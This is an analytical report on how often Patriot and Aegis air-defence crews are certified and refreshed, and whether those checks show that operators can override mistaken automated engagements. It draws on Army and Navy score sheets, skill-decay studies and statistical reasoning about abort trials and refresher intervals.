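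The six-month cycle lasted at least a decade. Robertson (2014), in *4-3 ADA Conducts Certification Training*, wrote that air-defence units typically certified on Table VIII twice a year, with a brigade team watching each crew step by step. The battery he describes had what one sergeant called a "severe lack of personnel", so it put leaders and soldiers in positions they didn't normally fill. This was useful cross-training for a crew that might one day have to double up, but it also means that a crew may later fight with different members from those it certified with.

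Units can also find it difficult to keep to the schedule. Lessmeister reported that one battery's attempt in May 2015 was its first as a whole battery since it returned from a deployment in 2014. The gap may have been longer than 180 days, depending on when in 2014 it returned.

The Army still uses Table VIII, which *Chief Explains Air Defense Artillery Table VIII* (ShirleyJones, 2025) describes as an intermediate certification of a unit's ability to operate and defend collectively. Two 2026 Army items from Fort Hood emphasize different parts of it. *1-62 ADA Conducts Table 8 Gunnery Drill to Build Air Defense Readiness* (Epperley, 2026) mentions detecting, tracking and engaging simulated threats, and *An Air Defense Tactician from 1-62 ADA highlights the importance* (DVIDS, 2026) mentions moving the equipment quickly, setting it up and taking it down.

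The Army's current training circular for Patriot does not appear to be public, so it is unclear from open sources whether the 180-day rule still applies, or whether crews must now identify tracks by hand, abort engagements and work in a degraded mode at each certification. The older score sheets are the best available guide to what the Army has checked.

### What a Patriot evaluator scored

One of the two drills on the sample sheets in Biggs's thesis is setting up the control station. It is scored out of 100, with a pass mark of 70. A crew that takes too long to get the system ready loses 31 points and so fails automatically. For Table VIII, crews had 45 minutes to be ready to engage.

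The second drill is the air battle, which is scored out of 200 with a pass mark of 140. Evaluators take off three points for each step done wrongly and six for each step left out. They take off 61 points each time crew error leads to shooting at a friendly aircraft, so one such error fails the crew. They take off 30 each time crew error lets a hostile aircraft or missile reach a defended site. A crew that made no other mistakes could let two through and still pass with exactly 140.

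All three fallback skills appear on the air-battle sheet in some form. The tactical control officer must verify the identity of every target, challenge tracks manually with IFF, and pick out aircraft that break the airspace rules. He must also use the engagement override switches to keep the system from engaging aircraft that are not hostile. Evaluators also question the crew on the orders to hold fire and cease fire. The sheet has no separate mark for terminating a missile after launch, which an Army board thought the tactical director should have done in the F/A-18 case.

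The degraded-mode items are more thorough. In one, the battery loses its data link to higher headquarters. In another, it loses all outside communication and has to fight alone, as the battery that shot down the Tornado was doing. In both, the battery earns credit for quickly recognising the loss, which is the first part of the skill and the easiest for a trainer to skip. The sheet has no item for losing the radar picture or finding that it is false.

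Several of the items that require judgement, such as recognising a hostile act and choosing how to fire after assessing the track, apply only to aircraft and similar targets. For ballistic missiles, the sheet requires the crew to report anything unusual about a track but gives no specific mark for doubting its label. The checklist for taking up an alert state includes automatic engagement for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode, an arrangement that looks much like the one in which the F/A-18 was lost.

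How often a crew practised any one of these skills depended on the scenario. The manual set an interval for the table as a whole, so a crew could certify every 180 days but actually need the override switches in only some of those certifications. A crew that left out the override step lost six points if no friendly aircraft was hit as a result.

### One battalion's calendar

Units build their own programmes within these rules. Hawley and Mares described the programme that the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment used in 2007. A new soldier had 90 days to finish the basic tables, which ended with a fairly quiet air battle (scenario 5 in the library), 180 days to pass Table VIII as part of a crew on scenario 11, and 270 days to pass Table XII on scenario 16.

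*Sustainment training* came next, to maintain and improve what the crew had learned. It consisted largely of reading manuals and attending tactical seminars, along with "periodic refresher training" for as long as the soldier stayed in the battalion. As Hawley and Mares described it, the programme set deadlines for reaching each level but no interval for the refreshers. Its introduction called air battle skills "highly perishable".

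The programme assumed that new soldiers already knew the basics. Army schools had officially brought them up to Table IV, but trainers in the units generally doubted that they met that standard. Hawley and Mares advised repeating the basic material, especially if more than a month had passed between school and crew training. This is one of the few cases where anyone writing about these programmes based a training decision on the time since earlier training, and they offered the one-month figure as practical advice without citing a measurement.

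They also thought that 270 days was too short, based on the psychologist Donald Norman's rule of thumb that entry-level expertise takes about 5,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. The Army considers a crew that has passed Table VIII ready to deploy, but they called it a "novice" crew, able to handle ordinary problems but likely to struggle with ambiguous ones.

### Reloading missiles on the same schedule

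Each Patriot battery also has crews who load new missile canisters onto a launcher with a crane. The work is physical and practised, with a clear order of steps and visible results. Savannah's *Deployed PATRIOT reload crew certifiably ready* reports that these crews certify 90 days after a new member joins and every 180 days after that. They have an hour to load four canisters. The crew in the article, which had two new members, took 53 minutes.

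The manual set the same 180-day interval for the console crews' Table VIII, but the evidence on skill decay suggests that the two crews' skills fade at different rates. Physical skills lasted better than cognitive ones in the 1998 meta-analysis, and Chaparral gunners who kept the manual beside them lost little in four months on tasks that included this kind of step-by-step work. The shared interval is therefore probably either shorter than reload crews need or too long for console crews, who must judge mislabelled tracks.

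The 90-day rule for a new member is sensible because a new member changes the crew. Console crews lose members too, so a similar rule would suit them.

### Warships

Biggs judged the Navy's certification process for ballistic missile defence broadly similar to the Army's. The Navy's 2006 surface force training manual requires a ship to certify in each of its missions before it deploys. A typical cruiser or destroyer has twenty missions. Assessors from the Afloat Training Group, the Navy's training and inspection body for ships, watch the crew work through increasingly difficult scenarios, and a member of the staff of the ship's immediate superior is also on board.

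The Navy expects a ship's crew to train itself between assessors' visits, so the assessors grade the ship's training team as well as the people at the consoles. One item on the sample score sheet compares the ship's marks for itself with the assessors' marks, and a gap of more than ten per cent gets the worst rating. An armed force that leaves refresher training to its units needs something like this, because otherwise a unit that grades itself generously would look better than one that grades itself honestly.

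Ships also had to complete a ballistic missile defence exercise every quarter, using the simulators built into the combat system or portable ones. Results on the score sheet appear to expire after 90 days for the main tracking and engagement scenario, 120 for the written tests and 210 for the training team's work. They count towards a readiness score, which drops if a ship lets them lapse.

The sheet covers working with broken equipment in some detail. Watchstanders have to notice, report and investigate a fault, switch to another configuration if there is one, and report within five minutes if the system is down. The sheet has no item for cancelling an engagement. The closest item is whether the crew knows the "firebreaks" in its weapon systems, the points where someone can interrupt the firing sequence. But this sheet is for ballistic missile defence, where there are few friendly targets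 to hit by mistake. Ships certify separately in air defence, and a crew may practise stopping a shot there.

A ship's certificate doesn't cover how the ship works with other ships and aircraft. A certified ship was supposed to go on to advanced training with its strike group, but Biggs thought it quite likely that an urgent mission would override this, given how the first missile-defence destroyers had deployed in 2004 and 2005. In the Gettysburg case, too, the cruiser and its strike group had done little training together.

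### Short-range crews and other armed forces

Other Army air-defence weapons use the same table numbering as Patriot. One is Avenger, a short-range system mounted on a light vehicle, whose crews rely more on seeing the target themselves. In February 2026 an Avenger battery went through Tables VIII, IX and X during a multinational exercise in Romania, according to the U.S. Army's *Air Defenders deliver defensive fires during Dynamic Front 26 in Romania* (2026). Certifying the crews was one of the battery's stated objectives. Certifying during an exercise that is already planned saves time, but it makes the interval between certifications depend on a schedule that others set.

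Deployed Patriot crews can do the same on a live mission. The U.S. Army's *Train as you Fight* describes a battery that passed Table XII while manning its system in the Pacific, the first there to do so. The crews practised advanced air battles, hurried missile reloads and quick changes of alert state. Unlike training at home, this lets crews practise in the setting where they would have to perform. It also takes attention away from the real watch, so a battery needs enough people to do both.

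The US Marine Corps told its training command to update the manual for its Tactical Air Operations Center "as necessary" (U.S. Marine Corps, 2021). This unit watches an area of airspace and controls aircraft and missile defences in it. Biggs reported that the Army and Navy typically reviewed their missile-defence certification rules every two years.

The Israeli rules that American researchers reported cover how long initial certification takes, not how often officers must requalify. Hawley and Mares, drawing on a 2006 report, wrote that an Israeli officer needed at least 31 months of training, mixed with time in a unit, before full certification as a Patriot tactical control officer. American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft en route took 28 to 40 months. The American battalion allowed 270 days to reach Table XII, but it counted from the soldier's arrival at the unit after school,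 so the difference from the Israeli figure is somewhat smaller than it looks.

Defense Daily reported that two Japanese Patriot crews went to Fort Bliss in Texas to fire live missiles in what Raytheon, the manufacturer, called an "annual service practice". A live launch lets crews practice preparing and firing the real weapon, and it tests whether the equipment works. But it takes place on a range with a known target, so the crew has no reason to stop the launch.

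### The pilots' rule

Civil aviation has a simpler rule than any of these. Under US federal regulations, a pilot may carry passengers only after making three take-offs and three landings in the same kind of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Airline pilots have a similar requirement.

This rule requires only recent practice, and nobody grades the landings. The minimum is also low. The long-haul captains tested by Haslbeck and colleagues were landing about three times as often as the American rule requires, and some still strayed outside the licensing limits when they had to land by hand. Airlines therefore also test their pilots in simulators at regular intervals.

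The rule usefully specifies an act, landing, that a regulator can check in a pilot's logbook. The Patriot manual specified a whole exercise, and an operator who passed it might have used the override switches several times or not at all. An equivalent rule for air defence would require each operator to perform a minimum number of aborts, and to identify a minimum number of tracks without the system's label, within a set number of days.

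A similar rule requiring missile battery operators to perform aborts would cost more than the pilots' rule does. Every flight includes a take-off and a landing, so most working pilots stay current through their normal work. Operators perform no aborts on a quiet watch, so they would have to do nearly all of them on a simulator.

### The rules side by side

A dash means that the source gives no rule for that column.

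| Force and system | What the check covers | Interval | Who checks | If the crew or person fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army Patriot, Tables I–IV (2004 manual, in Biggs) | Individual basics | Within 90 days of arrival | The battery | No certification as a crew member |
| US Army Patriot, Table VIII (2004 manual, in Biggs) | Moving, setting up, daytime air battle | Within 180 days of arrival, then every 180 days until Table XII | The brigade, often with evaluators from another battalion | Decertification |
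| US Army Patriot, Table XII (2004 manual, in Biggs) | Harder air battle at night | Yearly | The brigade | Decertification |
| One Patriot battalion (2007, Hawley and Mares) | Refreshers after Table XII | "Periodic" | – | – |
| US Army Patriot reload crews (Savannah) | Loading four canisters within an hour | 90 days after a new member joins, then every 180 days | – | – |
| US Navy Aegis, ballistic missile defence (2006 manual, in Biggs) | Tracking, engaging, coping with equipment faults | Certification before deployment, exercise every quarter | Afloat Training Group and the ship's superior | No certification for the mission; a missed exercise lowers the readiness score |
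| Israeli Patriot officers (2006, in Hawley and Mares) | Full certification as tactical control officer | At least 31 months to qualify; no refresher interval given | – | – |
| Japanese Patriot (Defense Daily) | Live firing | Yearly | – | – |
| US civil pilots (federal regulations) | Three take-offs and three landings | Every 90 days | Flight records | No passengers until the pilot has made up the landings |

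### Where the intervals come from

None of these accounts links an interval to a measurement of how fast the skill fades. Biggs gives no reason for the 180 days or the yearly Table XII. Hawley and Mares suggested that certifying crews at 180 and 270 days might be "a practical necessity for unit status reporting purposes", which is an administrative reason. Units must regularly report their readiness to higher headquarters, and certification gives them a result to include.

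The intervals could still be about right by accident. On Tatel's average curve, someone who doesn't practise loses about half of the accuracy gained in training after six months and nearly four-fifths after a year. Crews do practise between certifications, so they should lose less, but the judgement an operator needs to question a label probably fades faster than the curve suggests. On these figures, a 180-day interval is defensible if crews practise regularly in between, and a yearly interval depends heavily on that practice. The rules describe this practice least, with the Navy's quarterly exercise as the main exception.

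Some of the missing information is secret. The Navy kept unit readiness ratings and its tactical scoring system for strike groups on classified networks, according to Biggs, but the training scores behind a ship's own certification were unclassified. Other gaps exist because commanders have discretion, as with the Patriot battalion's refreshers.

Evaluators marked more than 300 items when they certified a Patriot battery, but in 2008 they recorded the marks on paper, and no database covered all the Patriot units. If the Army had collected the marks in one place, it could have compared them with the number of days since each crew's last check to see which skills were declining and how quickly. The Navy already had a central system for its ships' results. Biggs recommended that the Army consider one too, mainly so that commanders and schools could see which crews were ready and what they commonly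 got wrong.

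## Do these checks show that a supervisor could take over?

Even if the Army had put every evaluator's mark into one database, the marks would be only as informative as the tests behind them. After the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley's team interviewed people who knew Patriot well. They often said that Table VIII, the certification a battery needs before it deploys, amounted to a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares agreed, and identified Table VIII as the "limited standard" that the Army's board of inquiry had complained about. A learner driver has an experienced driver in the next seat, whereas a Patriot crew has a battalion centre with limited control over it, and the battery that shot down the Tornado was working alone.

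### What a pass can hide

Evaluators mark a crew's performance in an air battle largely by checking steps. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, argued that a trainee could meet each task standard and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. Setting up the control station follows a fixed sequence, so an evaluator can tick off the steps and time them. In an air battle, the operator decides what to do next based on what is on the screen, and several orders of action can lead to the same good result. Counting omitted steps is therefore a poor way to judge whether the crew understood the situation.

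Under the 2004 score sheet, a crew failed if it fired even once at a friendly aircraft through its own error. But that rule matters only if the scenario includes a friendly aircraft that looks hostile. If every label is correct, a crew can complete all the verification steps without ever having reason to doubt a label.

Hawley and Mares thought that even a good scenario lost its training value after about three uses with the same trainees, who recognise it and begin to "game" it. Their scores may keep rising even if their judgement does not improve. Hawley and colleagues cited Rasmussen's warning that an abnormal event also becomes routine through repetition once it enters the training programme.

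The timing of the test also matters. In many safety-critical jobs, people take a refresher course and then a test. Landman, de Vries and Binsch (2022), in *Retention of military combat lifesaving skills during six months*, pointed out that such a test cannot show how much skill people had lost, because the refresher has just restored it. They trained 40 Dutch soldiers in combat first aid and tested them straight after the course, then two and six months later, with no refresher in between.

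Each test consisted of two 20-minute scenarios with a medical mannequin. The required treatment stayed the same, but the researchers changed the story, the order of the scenarios, and the source and location of the injuries. They asked the soldiers not to practise or tell each other what was coming. Performance had dropped by the two-month mark, and at six months the soldiers averaged almost six critical errors per scenario. The earlier tests gave the soldiers a little practice, so people with no practice might do worse.

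Treating a wound is very different from reading a radar screen. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of Patriot itself by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that works for the Pentagon. The institute's analysts applied an Army model of forgetting to a description of the original Patriot air battle task. They predicted that operators' performance would fall quickly after a period without use, but did not retest any operators.

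Patriot crews work up to Table VIII through easier crew tables, so they are fresh from practice at least the first time they take it. They also know roughly when the test will come, since the 2004 manual set deadlines in days. Because they can prepare, their scores are probably closer to their best performance than to their performance on an average night.

Crew members then leave, too early in Hawley's view, and a pass applies to a crew only while its members stay together. It's not clear how much a change of members affects performance. Hawley and Mares cited Army aviation research in which training in crew coordination worked as well as keeping the same aircrews together. Tank crews of strangers also did about as well as intact ones when everyone kept their usual job. American air traffic control is more cautious and requires controllers who move to a different centre to start their on-the-job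 training again.

Passing individual tests is weak evidence that crew members can work as a team. Cobb and colleagues, who studied Patriot for the US Army Research Institute, traced this to the way the Army decides what to teach. Its analysts break a mission into jobs, the jobs into tasks and the tasks into steps, usually out of context. This identifies which tasks people must coordinate, but not how they do it. Evaluators are unlikely to score what the analysis omits. Table VIII tests a whole crew together in an air battle, which is much better than adding up individual results, but a crew can complete its steps correctly without anyone having to contradict the officer.

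Most of these criticisms come from a small, connected group of researchers. Cobb and colleagues relied heavily on Hawley's reports, and two of them later worked on the interviews that Drzymala and colleagues published in 2019. That paper still described how to train and evaluate supervisory control as a gap in knowledge. The direct check would be to test certified crews without warning a few months after certification and compare the results with their certification scores, but no one seems to have published such a comparison.

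### What three good aborts prove

Even if an evaluator fixes all of these problems, a crew that usually fails to stop mistaken engagements could still stop three out of three by chance.

Let p be the crew's true chance of success on any one trial. If p stays the same and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. To find the worst crew that could plausibly have produced a perfect score, set that chance at 5%:

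pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

A crew that succeeds in only 37% of aborts would still get a perfect score in three trials one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore call 37% the lower limit at 95% confidence for a crew with that score. A force that calculated the limit this way for every crew would set it above the crew's true success rate at most one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that a particular crew is better than 37%.

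| Successes in a row, no failures | Lowest true success rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A crew that never fails needs n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln p trials to show a success rate of at least p. For a success rate of 95%, this gives 58.4, so the crew needs 59 successes in a row. If it fails once, it needs 93 trials in all.

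A short test also does little to separate good crews from mediocre ones. A crew that succeeds 80% of the time will pass three out of three about half the time, and one that succeeds half the time will do so one time in eight. A long test that requires a perfect run would reject many excellent crews, because even a crew with a true success rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a mistake.

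A crew that performs three aborts at each of two certifications a year would need about ten years to complete 59 trials. The operators Drzymala and colleagues interviewed averaged 2.9 years on Patriot, so the crew would have dispersed before the trials were finished, and the software would probably have changed too.

### More crews, more simulator runs

Running all 59 trials in a week would measure how well an alerted crew aborts. The formula assumes that each trial is a fresh test of the same ability, but by the second abort of the afternoon the crew has warmed up and expects a third. When a real label is wrong, what matters is the crew's first attempt, made without warm-up or warning, and each check provides only one such trial per crew.

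So a force would have to pool results across crews. If it picked 59 at random, gave each one unannounced abort, and all 59 succeeded, it could claim with 95% confidence that its crews succeed at least 95% of the time on average, but it could not claim this about any particular crew. If nine crews in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails, the average is 90%, but the tenth crew would still fail to abort when a pilot flew past.

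Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, a RAND Corporation study, found that a difference of one category on the military's entrance aptitude test mattered at least as much as a year of operator experience or frequent training. Operator and unit experience came next. Because crews differ in these ways, a pooled result from volunteers, or from one unusually experienced battalion, would be weak evidence about other crews.

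Pooling results across crews is much better suited to measuring decay. A force could test some crews soon after practice and others after six months, then compare the pass rates. It would need about 60 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70%. That is a large study for a small branch, but evaluators would eventually have enough data if they collected one cold trial at every certification.

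Simulators make trials easier to run, and software can vary a scenario more easily than a live exercise can, but repetition still limits the number of useful trials. If each of the 17 scenarios in the 2004 manual were a fixed script that lasted three uses, a crew would have 51 useful runs, fewer than the 59 needed even if every run required an abort. Those runs would also measure success only in the simulator. Hawley doubted that simulators alone could maintain supervisory skills, mainly because it is so hard to train for the extreme situations in which a person has to intervene.

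### What a valid check would contain

To support the claim that a crew can take over, a check would have to come without notice, during an ordinary shift, to whoever was on duty. The crew would get no warm-up, and their first attempt would count. The problem should come after a long uneventful stretch, because supervision is much easier for a crew that is fresh and expecting trouble.

The problem should come as a surprise to the crew, but evaluators need to be able to compare one check with the next. Hawley and Mares wanted benchmark scenarios of known difficulty. Landman and colleagues' method offers a way to build them by keeping the required action the same and changing everything around it. One month the mislabelled track might be a returning jet that appears as an anti-radiation missile, and the next a false track produced by interference. Crews in different batteries also talk to each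 other, so a scenario will surprise only the first few crews that meet it.

Crews should still know in general where their system is weak. Hawley and colleagues cited experiments by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder which found that people can manage imperfect automation if someone has warned them about the kind and source of its errors. If a service knew about a fault and kept it from its operators, a check built on that fault would show more about the service than about the crew. The service had kept a known IFF fault from Gettysburg's watchstanders.

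The machine should be right in most of the test cases. If a check has 20 proposed engagements and four are mistaken, a crew that aborts everything stops all four mistakes but also lets 16 attackers through. A crew that aborts nothing makes the right decision 16 times, so an overall score would give it 80% for doing nothing. Evaluators therefore need two scores, one for mistaken engagements stopped and one for sound engagements allowed to continue, with a minimum for each. Hawley worried about blind trust, but he also warned against operators who trust the automation too little and interfere during a mass attack.

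How often the machine should be wrong in a check is harder to decide. Research cited by Hawley and colleagues suggests that people cope worse with an automated system's failures when it is more reliable, so a check in which the machine errs one time in five is easier than real life. But if it erred once in 50 engagements, a rate chosen only for illustration, 59 abort trials would take 2,950 engagements. A force would struggle to make errors realistically rare and still run enough abort trials for statistical confidence.

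The clock should start at the first cue that something is wrong, before anyone calls for an abort, and stop when the crew completes the action. Evaluators could also record when somebody first voiced a doubt and when the officer decided, so that a slow crew would know whether it was slow to notice the problem, to speak up or to act. They would have to agree beforehand on when the screen first showed enough evidence of a problem. Otherwise they risk the hindsight bias that Hawley accused the Army board of in the F/A-18 case.

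Speed alone does not show that a supervisor could take over. The Dutch experiment compared two styles of initial training. Soldiers who had followed a more individual course worked faster at every test but made no fewer critical errors than the others.

### Who tests this way

No armed force seems to have published results from a check that meets all of these conditions. Among Patriot users, Israel comes closest. Hawley and colleagues reported in 2006 that Israeli operators had to take periodic hands-on exams after certification, and that anyone who failed automatically lost alert status. They gave no failure rate and did not say whether the exams were unannounced.

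Researchers have come closer than regulators to testing whether a supervisor could take over. Landman and colleagues withheld the refresher and varied the scenarios. Casner and colleagues secretly switched off a warning system before giving airline pilots faulty instruments. Both studies found serious errors by people whose jobs implied they were competent. Trials of new Patriot software have sometimes had a similar effect by accident, when events did not go as planned.

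### What trainers can say in reply

Trainers have good reasons for testing the way they do. An unannounced check needs evaluators, simulator time, new scenarios and someone to keep watch while the crew is tested. The 2004 manual let a battery certify with two control station crews, so testing one leaves only the other to keep watch. Commanders also have to report by a fixed date whether a unit is ready. A surprise test that takes a battery off alert during a deployment may do more harm than the weakness it reveals.

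Hawley and Mares themselves also defended routine drills. They argued that crews that can't yet handle an ordinary air battle learn little from an extraordinary one, so early training should have few ambiguities and no tricks. Surprises also teach very little unless an expert explains afterwards what the crew missed and why, and good instructors are scarce. However, Hawley and colleagues cited Klein and Pierce, who thought that much routine military training makes people less adaptable, because it drills them in procedures and shields them from mistakes. These positions are compatible, because drills can be the right way to begin training and still be poor evidence that a crew can overrule the machine.

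A force could keep its scheduled certification for readiness reports and add a few surprise checks whose results do not count against the unit. Commanders would then have little reason to tip off their crews, and the force would learn how fast the skill fades. But if a crew failed one of these checks badly, the force would have to choose between leaving people on alert who it knows cannot stop a mistaken shot and taking them off alert, as under the Israeli rule, which would give units a reason to find out when the next check is coming.

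## What refresher schedule would keep the skills alive?

A force could measure how quickly manual skills decay by testing some of its crews, without warm-up practice, at different times after training. Once it decided how much decline to accept, it could easily calculate from that rate how often to schedule refreshers.

### From a decay curve to an interval

Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of crews stop a mistaken engagement on the day they finish training, and 85% do so when tested cold 90 days later. The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which crews lose the same proportion of their remaining success rate in each equal stretch of time. After t days the success rate is

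p(t) = 0.95 × e^(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the time constant, the number of days it takes for success to fall to about 37% of its starting value. The 90-day result gives τ = 90 ÷ ln(0.95/0.85), or about 809 days.

The force then chooses a floor, the lowest success rate it will tolerate just before the next refresher. If the floor is 80%, the interval is

t = 809 × ln(0.95/0.80) ≈ 139 days

If a force waited 180 days between refreshers, the old interval for Patriot's Table VIII, about 76% of crews would succeed, and the average would have been below the 80% floor for nearly six weeks. A 90% floor would require a refresher every 44 days. The choice of floor is a judgement about risk, since at 80% one mistaken engagement in five goes ahead.

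Exponential decay may be the wrong shape. The soldiers who learned to recognise armoured vehicles lost skill quickly for three weeks and then held steady. A power-law curve also falls fast at first and then slows:

p(t) = 0.95 × (1 + t)^(−b)

With the same two results, b is about 0.025. This curve predicts 84% success at 180 days and reaches the 80% floor after about 1,060 days, or nearly three years. The formula's unit of time, one day, is also an arbitrary choice. With one week as the unit, the curve reaches the floor after about 400 days.

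All these curves pass through 95% at the start and 85% at 90 days, so tests on those two dates can't show which one is right. Testing on a third date would help, since the exponential curve predicts 92% at 30 days and 76% at 180, while the daily power law predicts 87% and 84%. But a force would have to test more than 200 crews at 180 days to tell the two curves apart reliably. Until it has such data, the shorter interval is safer.

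Small samples add to the uncertainty. If the 85% came from 51 successes among 60 crews, the true rate could plausibly be from 74% to 92%. Even if the decay is exponential, the interval could then be from about two to sixteen months.

Different skills also need refreshers at different intervals. Suppose that over 90 days, success at reloading missiles falls from 95% to 93%, while success at identifying tracks without the machine's label falls from 95% to 75%. If both decline exponentially, reloading reaches the 80% floor after about two years and track identification after 65 days.

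### Training longer, or spreading it out

A force can lengthen the interval between refreshers by continuing to train people after they first master a task. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) cites research in which repetition helped both before and after people became proficient. But a higher starting point doesn't add much time by itself. In the invented example, raising initial success from 95% to 98% extends the interval from 139 days to 164. To extend it much further, extra training would also have to slow the decay, which it mostly failed to do for the Chaparral gunners.

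Spreading the same training over more days looks like a better approach. Arthur, Day and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Decay, Transfer, and the Reacquisition of a Complex Skill*, a study funded by the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They taught 192 paid volunteers a commercial naval-warfare game in which the player commands an aircraft carrier's battle group. Everyone had ten sessions of about an hour, which one group completed in one week and the other in two.

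Eight weeks later, with no practice in between, the volunteers replayed the last mission they had trained on. The two-week group scored 19, down from 20 at the end of training, while the one-week group fell from 16 to 11. The gap on the retest was 0.46 standard deviations. However, both groups scored about −14 on a mission that nobody had played before, and the two-week group's advantage was no longer statistically significant after one refresher session. Spreading the refresher sessions over four days instead of two made no significant difference.

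Arthur and colleagues concluded that spacing out training sessions is worth the extra time if people may have to act without warning, but probably not if they can expect a refresher first. Air-defence crews can't expect one. Spacing makes the course longer but adds no instruction time, so it is an easy improvement, even though it apparently didn't help people handle unfamiliar situations.

### Practice, tests and mental rehearsal

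Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum, have compared different kinds of refresher in a simulated waste-water plant. The operator has to start up the plant by opening valves and switching on heaters in the right order and at the right time. Operators rarely do this, because automation runs the plant the rest of the time.

In three experiments with 80 engineering students each, Frank and Kluge trained everyone for two hours and tested them two weeks later. Halfway between, three-quarters of the students had a refresher of about 30 minutes, in one of three forms. The practice group ran the plant's start-up four times with the manual. The test group ran it once, after the experimenter told them that a small town's water supply depended on them and they had only one chance. The rehearsal group did not run the plant but did computer exercises, such as putting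 the steps in order and finding errors in a faulty sequence.

In one experiment the task was a fixed sequence of steps, in another the final steps depended on a temperature reading, and in the last students had to run two sequences at once. The table shows the average share of possible mistakes that each group made on its first attempt at the final test.

| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Steps that depend on a reading | Two sequences at once |
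|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Rehearsal exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| One-chance test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Practice with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |

Two weeks after training, the groups with no refresher produced 5% to 25% as much purified output as they had at the end of training. That exaggerates the loss, because the researchers compared each student's best attempt after training with the first attempt two weeks later. Even so, students' performance of the newly learned procedure fell sharply in those two weeks.

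The practice group made the fewest mistakes in all three experiments, though its lead over the one-chance test group was statistically significant only where the steps depended on a reading. Studies of classroom learning have often found a *testing effect*, in which people remember more after taking a test than after studying the material again. Frank and Kluge did not find this for their task, but their comparison favored practice because the practice group ran the start-up four times and the test group only once. Still, the results suggest that a certification test is not a substitute for practice for a missile crew.

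Mental rehearsal was weakest when the operator had to choose the next steps from a reading on the display. In that experiment, students produced less than one litre of purified output on average after rehearsal, compared with 160 litres after the one-chance test. A supervisor's job is much closer to this kind of decision than to following a fixed sequence.

Kluge and Frank's earlier *Counteracting skill decay* (2014) found a similar difference between skill and knowledge in two experiments with 68 people each. Practising or demonstrating the start-up preserved the skill. Rehearsal exercises and written tests preserved knowledge of the procedure, but the skill declined moderately. Hawley and Mares described a Patriot battalion whose sustainment training was mostly manuals and seminars, which would probably also preserve knowledge of the procedure more than skill. Its crews might be able to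 explain how to abort long after they had become slow at doing it.

### Watching other people's mistakes

Video may prepare people for unfamiliar situations better than written exercises do. During the eight-week gap in the naval-game experiment, some volunteers watched videos, each about ten minutes long, that showed a player handling a situation badly and then someone handling it well, with a narrator explaining both.

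The videos made no significant difference to performance on the familiar mission. On the new mission, volunteers who had watched them outperformed those who hadn't by 0.38 standard deviations. When everyone played that mission again after several refresher sessions, the gap was 0.44. This result matters more to supervisors than a better score on a familiar drill because they have to deal with unfamiliar cases.

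Arthur and colleagues gave 76 volunteers online access to the videos and offered cash prizes for the best scores after the break, but only 22 watched any. Those 22 were more confident and keener to master the game than the others, but no more able. If a battery put recordings of difficult engagements on a server and left soldiers to find them, the recordings would mostly reach the soldiers who needed them least. Scheduling ten minutes of viewing at the start of a shift would work better.

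### How short can a refresher be?

Crews rarely need to repeat the whole course. In the oil-rig experiment by Arthur and colleagues, a single two-hour session restored the original skill level. A research review by Marina Klostermann and colleagues found that even minor refreshers help people keep complex skills (reported by Ruhr University Bochum, 2022).

*What should I do now?* adds some support from two field studies in the chemical industry, which has no standard for refreshers comparable to aviation's. One used virtual reality to refresh the emergency skills of 24 trainee technicians. The other used a game, played on the job over three sessions, to refresh the teamwork skills of 45 people. Participants liked both, and the researchers thought both had potential to counteract skill loss. With so few participants, the studies are better evidence that short refreshers are practical than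 that they work. Refreshers also suit only people who once had the skill.

### Setting a date for each person

A fixed interval is too long for the people who forget fastest and too short for others. The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed software called the Predictive Performance Optimizer, which uses each person's past scores to estimate how quickly they learn and forget, then sets the date of their next session.

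The laboratory's underlying equation estimates the strength of a skill as

M = N^c × T^(−d)

N is the number of practice sessions so far, and T is the average time since those sessions, weighted towards the most recent. The constant c sets how fast the person learns. The decay rate d is smaller when earlier sessions were further apart, which represents the benefit of spacing. The time term is a power law, so skill fades quickly at first and more slowly later. A further step converts M into an expected score, and the next session is due just before that score drops below the floor.

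Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, tested the software on nursing students. They randomly assigned the students to four initial sessions spaced 1, 7, 30 or 90 days apart. Over the next year, the students refreshed their CPR skills every three months, every six months, or whenever the software prescribed. The researchers concluded that personalized scheduling may improve performance, make it less variable and reduce total training time.

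The method would be harder to apply to a missile crew. The software needs a series of scores for the same skill, but a cold abort test gives only a single pass or fail. Recording how long each operator takes to notice a problem and act on it would give it more detailed data. Separate refresher dates for each operator would also conflict with shift rosters and with the crew's need to practise together. The software would probably work best for skills that people can practise alone, such as identifying tracks.

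### Running the weapon with less automation

Operators could also keep their skills by using the real system with less automation, as some airline pilots do when they switch off the autopilot in good weather. A Patriot battery could work some shifts in semi-automatic mode.

That would give the crew practice in authorising engagements, but very little in identification, because the system still labels the tracks. A better exercise would hide the system's labels on one screen while operators classify the friendly and civilian aircraft that routinely cross the radar picture. They could then compare their answers with the labels and with what air traffic controllers know. This would give operators hundreds of real tracks to practise on at little cost, although almost none would be hostile or wrongly labelled.

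The strongest evidence for planned manual work is the link between airline pilots' recent hand-flying and their performance. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that assigned weapon crews to periods of manual operation and tested them later.

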